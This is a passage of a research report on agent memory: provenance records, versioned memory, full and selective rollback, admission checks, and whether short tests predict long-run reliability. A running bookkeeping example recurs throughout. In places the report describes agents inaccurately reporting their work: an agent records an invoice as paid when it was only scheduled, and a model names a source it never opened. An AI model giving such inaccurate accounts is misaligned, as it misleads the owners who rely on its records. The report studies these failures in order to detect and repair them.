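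## Trials of provenance, versioning and rollback for agent memory

The designer of an agent's memory can still decide what to keep, unlike the owners of old Xerox scans. Reinserting rules after compaction, discarding lessons after use and running health checks can prevent or reveal errors, but none of them removes a false note that the agent has already copied into other notes. To do that, someone has to know where each claim came from and be able to restore the memory to an earlier state.

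### What to record with each note

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing agents' claims to their evidence, lists what a memory system should save with each entry, including the type of source, the time, the agent that wrote the entry, the supporting evidence, what the agent did to that evidence, and any later changes. Without this information, a later check can only examine the entry's wording. The survey also recommends keeping raw observations separate from inferences. In the Halden story, the bank's "scheduled, awaiting approval" is an observation and "Halden invoice paid" is an inference.

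Ouyang and Hou (2026) describe a detailed record of this kind in *MemLineage*. They built it to stop attackers, but the record-keeping is just as useful for tracing accidental errors. Each entry lists its writer, the time, its parent entries and a weight for each parent. It also holds a hash of the source, a short code that changes if the source changes. Nobody can rebuild a bank's reply from its hash, so the firm has to keep the reply as well. The basic operations take less than a millisecond each.

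The harness can record who wrote a note and when, but it can't detect which entries in the context window influenced the note, so the note's parents are hard to identify. Ouyang and Hou's simplest option counts every entry the agent had just retrieved as a parent, which links a note about Halden to whatever else the search returned. Another option uses a second model to score each entry's influence and ignores low scores, which can lose links in long chains. In one of their scripted examples, the first link in a chain scores 0.9 and each later link scores 30% less than the one before, so a cut-off of 0.3 would keep the first four links and drop the fifth, which scores 0.22.

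*LMLineage* (2026) traces single sentences to their sources. In a recorded OpenClaw session, it attributed 66% of one sentence to a tool's output and the rest to the model. In another demonstration, it traced several sentences in a draft memory to the system prompt. The agent reads that prompt every time, so the sentences were redundant and the user could delete them. The developers were still measuring how such deletions affect the agent's work.

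If the model fills in the source itself, it can name a bank statement it never opened, much as models invent references in scientific papers. Ordinary software can also record a false source, as a script in Wu's assistant did. It is safer for the harness to attach the actual file or tool result. A memory with the right source can still be false, as "Halden invoice paid (source: bank's reply, Monday)" is, and the source only lets somebody find the mistake.

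### Keeping old versions

A versioned memory updates an entry by adding a new one and keeping the old one, marked as replaced. Each fact also needs two dates, one for when it was true and one for when the agent recorded it.

Suppose Halden writes on 20 March that its payment terms changed from 30 days to 14 on 1 March. The agent can use the date of the change to work out that an invoice from 10 March is due after 14 days. The date of the record shows that the agent scheduled that invoice for 30 days because it didn't yet know about the change. If the memory held only the date of the change, the agent would seem to have ignored the new terms. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that some memory systems already store both dates.

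Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, tested six memory systems on 100 short cases in which a fact changed. One system had a model rewrite outdated entries in place. It correctly answered every question about the current state, but only 42% of the questions about the earlier state. The five systems that kept the old entries answered at least 95% of the questions about the earlier state correctly.

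### Two ways to roll back

The bookkeeping agent's memory might contain these entries when the owner learns, on the second Thursday, that Halden never got its money.

| Entry | Day | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday | Bank's reply: "scheduled, awaiting approval" | The bank |
| 2 | Monday | "Halden invoice paid" (false) | Entry 1 |
| 3 | Wednesday | A customer's new delivery address | The customer's email |
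| 4 | Friday | Report that leaves Halden off the list of debts | Entry 2 and the other bills |
| 5 | Second Tuesday | "Halden account clear" (false) | Entries 2 and 4 |
| 6 | Second Wednesday | New payment terms from a hardware supplier | The supplier's letter |

A full restore returns the memory to its state just after entry 1. This removes all three faulty entries, even if nobody knows how they are connected. But it also removes the customer's new address and the hardware supplier's new terms, so the next delivery may go to the wrong place. The loss grows the longer the error goes unnoticed. If the agent writes 30 entries a day and the owner finds the error after 20 days, a full restore discards about 600 entries to remove a few faulty ones.

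Selective retraction withdraws entry 2 and follows the links from it. The system also withdraws entry 5, which has no independent support because the report it cites relied on entry 2 too. The report still has correct figures for other suppliers, so the agent should recalculate it. Entries 3 and 6 stay. This works only if the links are complete. If the agent had saved entry 5 without its sources, "Halden account clear" would stay in memory, and the agent could later conclude from it again that the invoice was paid.

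This method is much older than language models. In 1979, the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system that stored the justifications for each belief. When a justification failed, the system withdrew the beliefs that depended on it, except those with another valid justification.

In the model above, correcting a single note removes one error, while either kind of rollback can remove an error and the errors it caused. So rollback helps most when *b*, the rate at which errors cause further errors, is high.

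A full restore also requires knowing when the error began. If the owner knows which claim is false, they can find where it first appeared by checking whether the middle version contains it, then repeating this with the half of the history where it must have started. For 1,000 versions, this takes about ten checks. This search doesn't help an owner who only suspects that something in the notes is wrong.

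### Retiring entries that new evidence contradicts

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, tested a simple form of versioning. Each entry has a key, such as "Halden, payment terms", and a value, such as "30 days". The system counts how often new evidence under the same key supports the value (*s*) and how often it contradicts it (*f*), and estimates the chance that the value is still right as

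$$q = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}.$$

It retires the entry if *q* falls below 0.3 after at least five observations, or if there are at least three recent observations and fewer than about a third of them agree with the entry. A retired entry goes into an archive, where people can inspect it but ordinary searches don't return it.

In the main trial, an agent did 160 tasks in four phases of 40. In the third phase, the choices that had worked before became wrong. The researchers ran the trial 50 times with each kind of memory.

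| Memory | Success after the reversal |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| Append-only | 21% |
| Latest successful choice replaces the earlier one | 21% |
| Memory cleared after failures | 80% |
| TEPA | 95% |
| TEPA without retiring entries | 21% |

Outdated memory was therefore worse than no memory. TEPA failed about two of 40 tasks (95% success), mostly soon after the reversal, before enough contrary evidence had built up. Replacing the earlier choice didn't help because the agent saved only successful choices, and it had no new ones to save while it followed the old entry. The results were nearly the same when the tasks involved real files.

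These trials used simple programs that followed whatever the memory returned, with no language model. The 21% therefore applies to an agent that always follows its memory, and a model might notice that something was wrong. The researchers also supplied the keys, and when they made 20% of them wrong, TEPA's success fell to 78%.

In a similar test with users' preferences, success after the reversal was 14% with append-only memory, 84% with no memory and 87% with a version of TEPA that tries out entries before relying on them. Over all four phases, this version did no better than having no memory. Retiring old entries prevented the harm, but memory had little benefit in this test.

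Zhou and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V4-Flash answer questions about facts that had changed. With about 6,000 tokens of facts, TEPA scored 89% and append-only memory 58%, but simply keeping the latest value also scored 89%. With about 262,000 tokens, TEPA scored 0% and append-only memory 35%. The longer test had at most 100 questions, but a gap that large suggests TEPA has a serious problem with long histories.

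TEPA's rule suits facts that an agent uses often. The firm pays each Halden invoice only once, so the agent may never see enough contrary evidence to retire a false "paid" note. The agent should trust the bank statement over such a note the first time the two conflict.

### Withdrawing what followed from an error

TEPA retires the contradicted entry but doesn't check for others that depend on it. Wang and colleagues designed PACMI to trace those dependencies, and describe it as a truth maintenance system for memories written in ordinary language. In their trial, PACMI made 3 errors on 300 questions, while the best competing system made 29.

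Following the links probably contributed little to this. Without that step, PACMI made 11 errors instead of 3, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). Removing a separate check for outdated assumptions in the question itself had a much larger effect, raising errors on the 100 questions with such assumptions from 3 to 50. Each case also had only six old memories and room for five entries in the prompt, so the model nearly always saw the new fact. The researchers supplied the links, which a real agent would have to find.

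StateGraph, a system with the same lead author, tries to find entries that no longer hold because another entry has changed. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who is free on Friday afternoon, so the agent plans a review for 3 pm. The user then mentions a flight that afternoon, which contradicts the first fact, but doesn't mention the review. StateGraph looks for pairs of entries that might be connected and asks a model whether the second would still hold if the first stopped being true. It withdraws the second entry only if the answer is no and nothing else supports it.

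On 50 cases that the researchers wrote themselves, StateGraph's rate of wrongly withdrawn entries was 5.2%, and it failed to withdraw 10.8% of the entries it should have. The rate of wrong withdrawals rose to 25% when the system marked every connected entry as outdated. StateGraph's first search found 62.5% of the true links. If it missed links at random, it would find all three links in a chain of three about a quarter of the time, yet it scored 75% on the longest chains, on a measure that combines missed and wrong withdrawals. The researchers' explanation is that many of the links lead to entries that should stay valid, so missing them does no harm.

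These figures are preliminary, because the researchers ran no significance tests and did not keep a record of how many runs each result represents. The same model both proposes and checks the links, so it may repeat its own mistakes when checking. StateGraph used about 12,500 tokens and 92 seconds per case, compared with 3,500 tokens and 45 seconds for a simple search of the memory.

AGM, the standard theory of belief revision, sets out how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. Ding and colleagues report that Park (2026) built a versioned agent memory and proved that its updates and withdrawals satisfy the AGM rules. But as *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) points out, AGM doesn't distinguish derived beliefs from others once an agent holds them. A memory could therefore follow the rules and still have no record that "Halden account clear" came from "Halden invoice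 paid", unless it was designed to keep one.

### Restoring a snapshot on request

ChronoMem saves a complete snapshot of an agent's memory after every change. Most users don't know the version numbers, so they can ask for an earlier snapshot in ordinary language, such as "undo the update about the Paris trip". ChronoMem then searches short descriptions of the changes for the best match.

ChronoMem usually picked the wrong version. The right one ranked first for 20.5% of requests on LoCoMo, a set of long conversations, and in the top five for 38.9%. On a second benchmark it ranked first for 33.4% according to the results table, but 39.4% according to the text. Picking the wrong version is risky because ChronoMem deletes the later versions after a restore, so the user can't simply return to where they were. Showing the user the five best matches and keeping every version would be safer.

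Restoring memory to an earlier state helped when Su and colleagues had models answer questions as if the later events had never happened. On LoCoMo, Llama 3.1 8B scored 36% after a restore, 19% when it saw the whole history with an instruction to ignore the later part, and 29% when it used a search for relevant entries. The two other models tested, also small, showed the same pattern. At least with models of this size, telling a model to disregard a false note therefore works much less well than removing it.

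Other projects borrow from git, the version control program most software developers use. *Git Context Controller* (2025) gives an agent commands to save its state, start a branch, merge it back and review the project. It saves the notes and the code together, so their versions always match. *GitHarness* (2026) saves a version after every turn that ends normally, and a failed turn leaves the history unchanged. But a turn in which the agent writes a false note also ends normally, so the false note is saved. *GitOfThoughts* (2026) stores the steps of an agent's reasoning this way, but found that the content of an old worked example hardly mattered unless the agent could copy the answer from it.

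*Why Git Is the Memory Solution for the Agentic Development Lifecycle* (2026) concludes that the main constraint is capture, meaning whether anyone saved the information. Its tests used the researchers' own projects and a single automated judge, so they are weak evidence on whether git works better than other kinds of memory. But no kind of rollback can restore information that was never saved. If the agent saved only "Halden invoice paid" and not the bank's reply, no earlier version of its memory shows what actually happened to the payment.

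### Checking a note before saving it

Admission control is meant to keep bad entries out of memory so they don't have to be removed later. *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that combines simple rules with one model call to decide what is worth storing. The system scored 0.583 on LoCoMo, where 1 would mean storing everything it should and nothing else. It was 31% faster than systems that leave the whole decision to a model. The type of content was the most useful factor in the decision.

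Because a note can be worth storing and still be false, *ConsistencyGate* (2026) checks each new fact against its source text. It prompts a model several times to judge whether the text supports the fact, and stores the fact only if the average score is high enough. This could well have kept the Halden note out of memory, because "scheduled, awaiting approval" doesn't support "paid". Repeating the question helps with random errors, but not if the model consistently misreads "scheduled" as "paid".

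The check also tests only whether the note matches its source. If the bank's website shows the wrong status, or the agent opens the statement for the wrong month, the note can be wrong and still pass.

### What products offer

Ding et al. and Su et al. examined the official documentation of several products. The first three in the table are finished products, and the others are tools for developers.

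| Product | What users or developers can do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | View, change and delete saved memories, or switch memory off | Saved memories, chats, files and connected apps need separate deletion |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ask what it remembers, change or remove memories, or switch memory off | An organisation's settings decide whether memory is available |
| Claude Code | Edit the memory files directly | The files are instructions that the model reads, and don't enforce anything by themselves |
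| Google's Vertex AI | See earlier versions of a memory and restore one by its number | Works on one memory at a time |
| Google's Agent Development Kit | Return a session to an earlier point | Doesn't restore data shared between sessions or anything in outside systems |
| OpenAI's Agents SDK | Remove recent items from a conversation's history | Affects only that history |

Users can inspect and edit memories fairly easily, but Ding and colleagues find that products rarely show which memories came from which others, or which outside actions a memory influenced. An owner who deletes the memory "Halden invoice paid" would have to search for any copies by hand. Claude Code's memory files are plain text, so a firm can keep them in git and see every change.

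### Storage, privacy and review

Storage is the smallest burden of versioning an agent's memory. Suppose an agent writes 10,000 notes of 200 bytes each, 2 megabytes in total. Saving a complete snapshot after every note would take about 10 gigabytes, because the average snapshot contains 5,000 notes. That much storage is still cheap, and git-like systems need much less because they store unchanged files only once.

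However, keeping everything can conflict with privacy. The firm can't honor a customer's request to delete their data if the memory never deletes anything. Ouyang and Hou's log, for example, marks an entry as deleted but keeps its original record. Links between entries can also help the firm find notes and summaries that contain the customer's data.

People's time is harder to save, because somebody has to notice the error, decide which claim is wrong and confirm what to withdraw. Too many links between entries add to this work, since a single correction may then flag hundreds of sound entries. PACMI makes one extra model call for each new fact and up to one more for each question. In its trial this came to 400 extra calls, compared with 100 for the systems with the next-highest count. If a firm asks its agent many questions and seldom corrects a fact, most of these checks would find nothing.

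### When the error has left the memory

Neither kind of rollback can recall a payment or an email. In the Halden example, the owner has already read Friday's report and may have spent money that the firm owes. People can only compensate for such effects, for instance by sending a corrected report or asking for a refund.

Only 27 of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues surveyed offer any form of rollback, and none reports how often recovery succeeds after memory has gone wrong or what resources it requires. The 27 include systems that only restore a stored fact and systems that undo a half-finished task, so even fewer deal with effects outside the agent. None of the surveyed works from before 2025 offer rollback, compared with 9.5% of those from 2026.

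A restore can also cause new harm. Suppose the agent pays a supplier on Wednesday and the owner restores Monday's memory on Thursday. The restored memory lists the bill as unpaid, so the agent may pay it again. Pakhomov and colleagues saw Claude Sonnet 5 similarly repeat completed work after false reports of failure. Ding and colleagues suggest recording outside actions separately and, after a restore, reusing the recorded result instead of sending the request again. The furniture firm's bank statement already records its payments, so the agent should read it after any restore before preparing another payment.

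## Whether short tests predict long-run reliability

An owner who wants to know whether an agent can keep the books for two months would prefer a shorter test. Most evaluations of agents start from a clean state, last minutes or hours, and end with a reset. Such a test might be used to predict which of two models will do better over a long run, how much damage will build up, or what new kinds of failure will appear. Each use has to be checked separately, because a test can rank two agents correctly and still give a poor estimate of how much either will damage the ledger.

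### Which model does better

DELEGATE-52 scored 19 models after every second edit in a series of 20. The models ranked in nearly the same order after two edits as after 20, with a rank correlation of 0.97, where 1 would mean an identical order. Only ten of the 171 pairs of models had switched places by the end.

The correlation is high partly because the models differed so much. GPT-4o started at 45.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 96.8%, so even a rough test could tell them apart. Six of the models scored between 90.8% and 92.7% after two edits. They finished between 48.3% and 66.1%, and four of the 15 pairs among them reversed order. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 started almost level, at 91.5% and 91.1%, but GPT-5 finished at 48.3% and Kimi at 64.1%.

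The paper takes such cases as evidence that short simulations are insufficient, but a slightly longer one would have been enough to rank the models. GPT-5 lost another 10.6 points in its second round trip, while Kimi lost 5. After four edits, only six of the 171 pairs of models were in the wrong order, and each of those pairs finished within two points of each other.

These conditions favour a short test, because the later edits were of the same kind as the early ones and often repeated them. Even so, there was no sign after the first two edits that unrelated files harmed GPT-4.1, but removing those files raised its score after 20 edits by 2.8 points.

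A similar divergence occurs in robotics. In *CRONOS* (2026), robots performed four tasks in a row without anyone resetting the scene in between. Control models trained without resets did about as well on the first task as those trained the ordinary way. On the second task, the model OpenVLA succeeded 40% of the time after training without resets and 26% after ordinary training, and the gap kept growing.

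### How much damage builds up

The simplest forecast applies the earlier calculation for GPT-5.4 to the other models. If every round trip preserves the same share *s*, the score after ten round trips is $s^{10}$.

| Model | After 2 edits | Forecast for 20 edits | Actual score after 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72.2% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 55.6% | 71.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 55.0% | 73.1% |
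| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 41.1% | 48.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39.4% | 64.1% |

The forecast is too pessimistic for all 19 models. Applying the same correction to every model would not fix it, because the error is 7 points for GPT-5 and 25 points for Kimi.

One reason is that some documents are much more fragile than others. Suppose that half of a model's documents survive every edit intact and the other half lose 11.4% of their remaining content in each round trip. The average after one round trip is 94.3%, the same as GPT-5.4's. After ten, half the documents are still perfect and the others are down to 30%, so the average is 65%, well above the forecast of 56%. In general, if document *i* keeps a share $s_i$ each time and there are *m* documents, then

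$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{10} \;\ge\; \left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i\right)^{10},$$

with equality only if all the documents are equally fragile. The repeated edits probably explain much of the remaining error.

In the example, a firm whose documents are all of the fragile kind would end with its ledger at 30%, far below the forecast, even though that forecast looked too pessimistic on average. Such a firm would learn more from testing a few edits on its own ledger than from a benchmark's average.

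### What clean tests can rule out

Some failures are too rare to show up in a handful of tests. Suppose an agent has a probability *p* of a serious failure on any given day, and passes *n* independent one-day tests without one. The highest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with this result, at the usual 95% level, satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 clean one-day tests, the daily failure rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, the chance of at least one serious failure over 60 days is 45%. Supporting a claim that the 60-day risk is below 5% would require about 3,500 clean tests.

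It could instead complete 59 clean runs of 60 days each, for about the same total number of days. Short tests can run side by side and finish sooner, but 300 one-day tests from a clean state only test the agent's first day. They support the claim only if the agent is as reliable on day 40 as on day 1.

Short tests can badly overestimate long-run reliability. For example, a hypothetical agent might have a 0.1% failure rate on day one that rises by 0.1 percentage points each day as errors build up in its notes. It would have a 74% chance of passing all 300 one-day tests, but an 85% chance of failing at some point in 60 days of real work.

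Counting each day of one long run as a separate test doesn't solve the problem, because a single bad note can affect many days. For this reason, *Persistent Retrieval for Conversational Agents* (2026), which tests agents on long series of questions, does not treat its turns as independent trials. It also asks the questions in a fixed order, so a later turn may go worse because its question is harder.

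A simulated clock can shorten the wait for long-run results. *SCLATE* (2026), a system for training and testing agents, includes a sequence of 346 rounds that covers 30 simulated workdays. But the agent still has to do all the work, and each long run still provides only one sample.

### Persistent agents against reset agents

Researchers can test whether accumulated state changes an agent's reliability by giving the agent the same tasks with and without that state. Their results are mixed.

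*HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) tested agents in a simulated world of 70 web applications, on 32 everyday projects whose later steps depend on earlier decisions and files. The strongest model fully completed 38.5% of the subtasks with a standard harness, and no agent finished a whole project. On a sample of subtasks, agents did substantially worse inside the projects than when given the same subtasks separately. Errors inherited from earlier steps could explain this difference, but so could a longer and more crowded context.

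In *No Reset*, Froger and others (2026) turned two established benchmarks into continuous sessions: GAIA2, which tests personal assistants, and SWE-Bench Pro, which tests programming. Voss (2026), in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*, reports that agents with good scores on the ordinary versions did noticeably worse once files, context and earlier errors carried over, and that training on sequences of tasks made them more reliable. The article gives no figures for either effect.

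Persistence often helped in a third comparison. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested five agents on series of three to five related tasks, such as forecasting traffic or electricity use from past data. An agent had 30 minutes per task to write code, run experiments and choose a final solution. In one condition it kept its session and files from task to task, and in the other it started each task from scratch. The table's measure of search is higher when agents find good solutions early, and all scores range from 0 to 100.

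| Agent | Gain in search from persistence | Final score with resets | Change in final score from persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | 80.5 | −0.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | 79.9 | −0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | 73.1 | +0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | 72.9 | +0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | 70.3 | +7.6 |

The persistent agents were ahead by 24 points on average after a quarter of the time, but by only 1.2 points at the deadline. Their lead came from reaching a first working solution sooner or from that solution being better, not from improving it faster afterwards.

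Rankings may also depend on persistence. Sonnet 4.6 ranked last of the five with resets but would have ranked third with persistence. This is weak evidence, because Qin and colleagues ran most comparisons only once. Sonnet's median gain was 1.3 points, so a few tasks account for most of its average gain.

Some agents applied an earlier lesson too broadly, as the bookkeeping agent might if it applied its 45-day rule to Halden. A series of three to five tasks leaves few later tasks for such a lesson to affect. The researchers suggest using series of hundreds of tasks, which would also force the agents to compact their histories.

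*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) used a longer series of 200 puzzles, in which 25 kinds of puzzle each appeared eight times with new content. Agents were penalized for hints and wrong answers, and a second run wiped their notes before every puzzle. The notes of GLM-5.3 Flash avoided 12% of the penalties that a perfect memory could have avoided, with a 95% interval from −16% to 36%, so they may have been useless or even harmful. When experts told the model to write, check and save a program for each kind of puzzle, it avoided 62%. The value of persistent memory evidently depends on how an agent keeps its notes, which a test with resets does not measure.

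"Persistence" covers both keeping old records and continuing to change them. *EvoLink-Bench* (2026) separates the two by adding a frozen agent, which keeps its state but no longer updates its memory after each task. The frozen agent's score minus the reset agent's gives the effect of having the records. The updating agent's score minus the frozen agent's gives the effect of the updates. For the bookkeeping agent, a low first difference would suggest that its existing notes are bad, and a low second difference would suggest that it updates them badly.

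*LongDS-Bench* (2026) reset the agent's code environment once in the middle of long data analyses. The reset helped on tasks where the agent had been doing badly and hurt on tasks where it had been doing well, as one would expect if a reset removes both errors and useful work. But some of this pattern would appear even if resets had no effect, because the researchers grouped the tasks by their scores without a reset and then compared those same scores with the reset runs. A task with an unluckily low score tends to go better on any second attempt.

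Developers can also reset the agent and keep only the work. Cheng (2026), in *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution*, describes a system that repeatedly replaces its agents while the software project continues. Over more than 120 hours and 1,000 agent sessions, it built a compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run. In a second compiler project, the software still passed all its tests after the system had replaced its agents several times. Long-running work need not deteriorate if each change is checked before it enters the project, as it was here. But a compiler, unlike a supplier ledger, comes with unusually thorough tests.

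### Failures that need length or time

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, examined how the causes of failure change with task length. They defined length as the smallest number of actions that would complete the task, so an agent's wasted steps don't count. For example, buying headphones for under $200 on one website has a length of eight, even if an agent takes 50 actions to do it. The team made tasks longer by adding necessary steps or by joining independent tasks. They collected more than 3,100 records of agents based on GPT-5 and Claude models, working with websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots.

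As tasks got longer, planning errors and memory failures, such as forgetting a constraint, came to dominate. According to the paper, planning errors also occur in short tasks, as do false assumptions, misread instructions and failure to notice a change in the surroundings. A short test can therefore show that an agent makes planning errors, but not that they will become its main problem in longer tasks.

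The task length at which agents broke down varied with the kind of work. A simulated robot could fail completely when a task required three steps in a row, while agents on websites coped with similar numbers of steps. A firm therefore can't assume that a safe length for one kind of work will be safe for another.

A language model classified the failures, and the team checked its labels against human labels on 40 records. Agreement was 0.84, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Two people agreed with each other at only 0.61, so the boundaries between categories are somewhat blurred. Every task also began from a clean state, so the results concern long tasks and provide little evidence about an agent that does short tasks for months.

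Some failures depend more on elapsed time than on the number of steps. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) used a simulated clock to resume conversations after a long gap. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved all 70 ordinary date problems, but after the gap it kept using the old time frame in 21 of 25 cases. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did so in none of 21 cases. A bookkeeping agent with this fault could resume work after a two-week holiday closure and treat overdue bills as not yet due.

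An agent's tools can also change during a deployment. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* added tools, written procedures and specialist helper agents in stages, without carrying over the agent's earlier experience. Agents could no longer do some tasks they had solved before, with a measured loss of 34.7% in the worst case. In a related design, *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) uses 18 simulated settings that change while an agent works through a series of requests, so the agent has to revise what it has saved.

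A test of how an agent handles a gap in time or a new set of tools can be short, once somebody has thought of that situation. Direct questions can miss failures, since agents that recite a fact perfectly may still fail to use it in a task.

### Short tests from old or damaged records

A compromise is to keep the test short but start it with records that already contain errors. This can measure the rate at which the agent repairs errors (*r* in the model above) and the rate at which existing errors cause new ones (*b*), both of which are hard to measure in a short test that starts with clean records.

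With two-day tests from a clean start, testers would need almost 8,000 trials each of agents A and B from the theory section to tell them apart. If they instead planted ten errors in each agent's records and ran it for one day, A would make 0.4 new errors on average and B would make 1.4, because each existing error causes more new ones in B. Eight trials of each agent would then be enough for the difference to reach twice its standard error.

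Deciding whether B's errors will grow is harder. B's existing errors cause new ones at a rate of 12% a day and are repaired at a rate of 10%. Even if the testers already knew how often B makes fresh errors, they would need about 230 one-day trials to tell these rates apart to the same standard, which is still a small fraction of 8,000.

Researchers have tried parts of this approach. Pakhomov and colleagues in effect ran short tests from a damaged state when they interrupted agents after a wrong entry and handed the work to new ones. *StateWise* (2026) tests a method for checking and repairing stored records before an agent acts on them. Its agents did 32 series of four tasks, starting from deliberately corrupted memory. Between tasks the researchers erased everything except the memory, so a repair could help later tasks only if it had been saved there.

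| Memory | Success on first task | Success on the next three |
|---|---|---|
| Correct from the start | 93.8% | 91.7% |
| Corrupted, no repair | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Corrupted, with MemLineage | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Corrupted, with StateWise | 90.6% | 92.7% |

The repairs lasted, and the repaired agents did as well as those with correct memory. MemLineage, which records where entries came from, made no difference. Agents with no memory also failed every task, so the tasks depended entirely on the stored records. The scores measure repair much better than spread because they count completed tasks. An agent that fails because of one false record gets the same score as an agent that also copies the record into five others.

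*SWE-Residual* (2026) uses damage that arises naturally. One set of agents works on programming tasks for up to eight hours. Other agents then attempt the same tasks with equal budgets, starting either from scratch or from the state the first agents left. This comparison isolates the effect of inherited work on fresh sessions. The different tasks in SlopCodeBench and SWE-Milestone prevent such a comparison.

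Planted errors are convenient because testers know where they are, but they may be too easy to repair. Unlike an error planted yesterday, the errors in a six-week-old ledger have survived every check made so far. A planted "Halden invoice paid" is also easier to doubt if no other record repeats it. Testers could also plant the records that repeat it, including the Friday report and the later note that cites it.

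The most realistic starting point would be a copy of a working agent's own records. An accountant would first have to check the copy against invoices and bank statements to count the errors already in it. The tester could then run the agent for a day on the audited copy and for a day on a corrected one, and trace whether the agent repaired each old error, left it alone or built on it. None of the tests above does all of this. The audit would take time, but the owner would also learn from it how accurate the real books are.

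### What only long operation reveals

A test that starts from an old state still contains only the conditions its designers included. In Wu's personal assistant, a backup failed silently for 60 days because of an operating system restriction. No test of the agent's notes would have found the failure, and nobody could have measured a 60-day delay in less than 60 days. Similarly, England's Covid-19 cases went missing only once the number of tests had grown.

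An owner who checks every entry in the first week may read only the totals by the tenth week. The repair rate then falls even though the agent is the same, so a trial in which paid testers read everything would overestimate the repair rate.

Recovery seems to work worse in practice than its designers promise. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) reviewed public evidence on 50 systems for running agents, 12 of them research systems. Of 128 reports from real use, 19 described a full recovery, 54 a partial one and 45 a failure. Rollback led to full recovery in 1 of 15 reports, and resuming from a saved checkpoint in 1 of 27. These rates are probably too low, since people have more reason to write about a recovery that failed. But the research systems, which offer the strongest guarantees, had demonstrated those guarantees only on benchmarks, and Hapuarachchi found no reports of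 these systems in real use.
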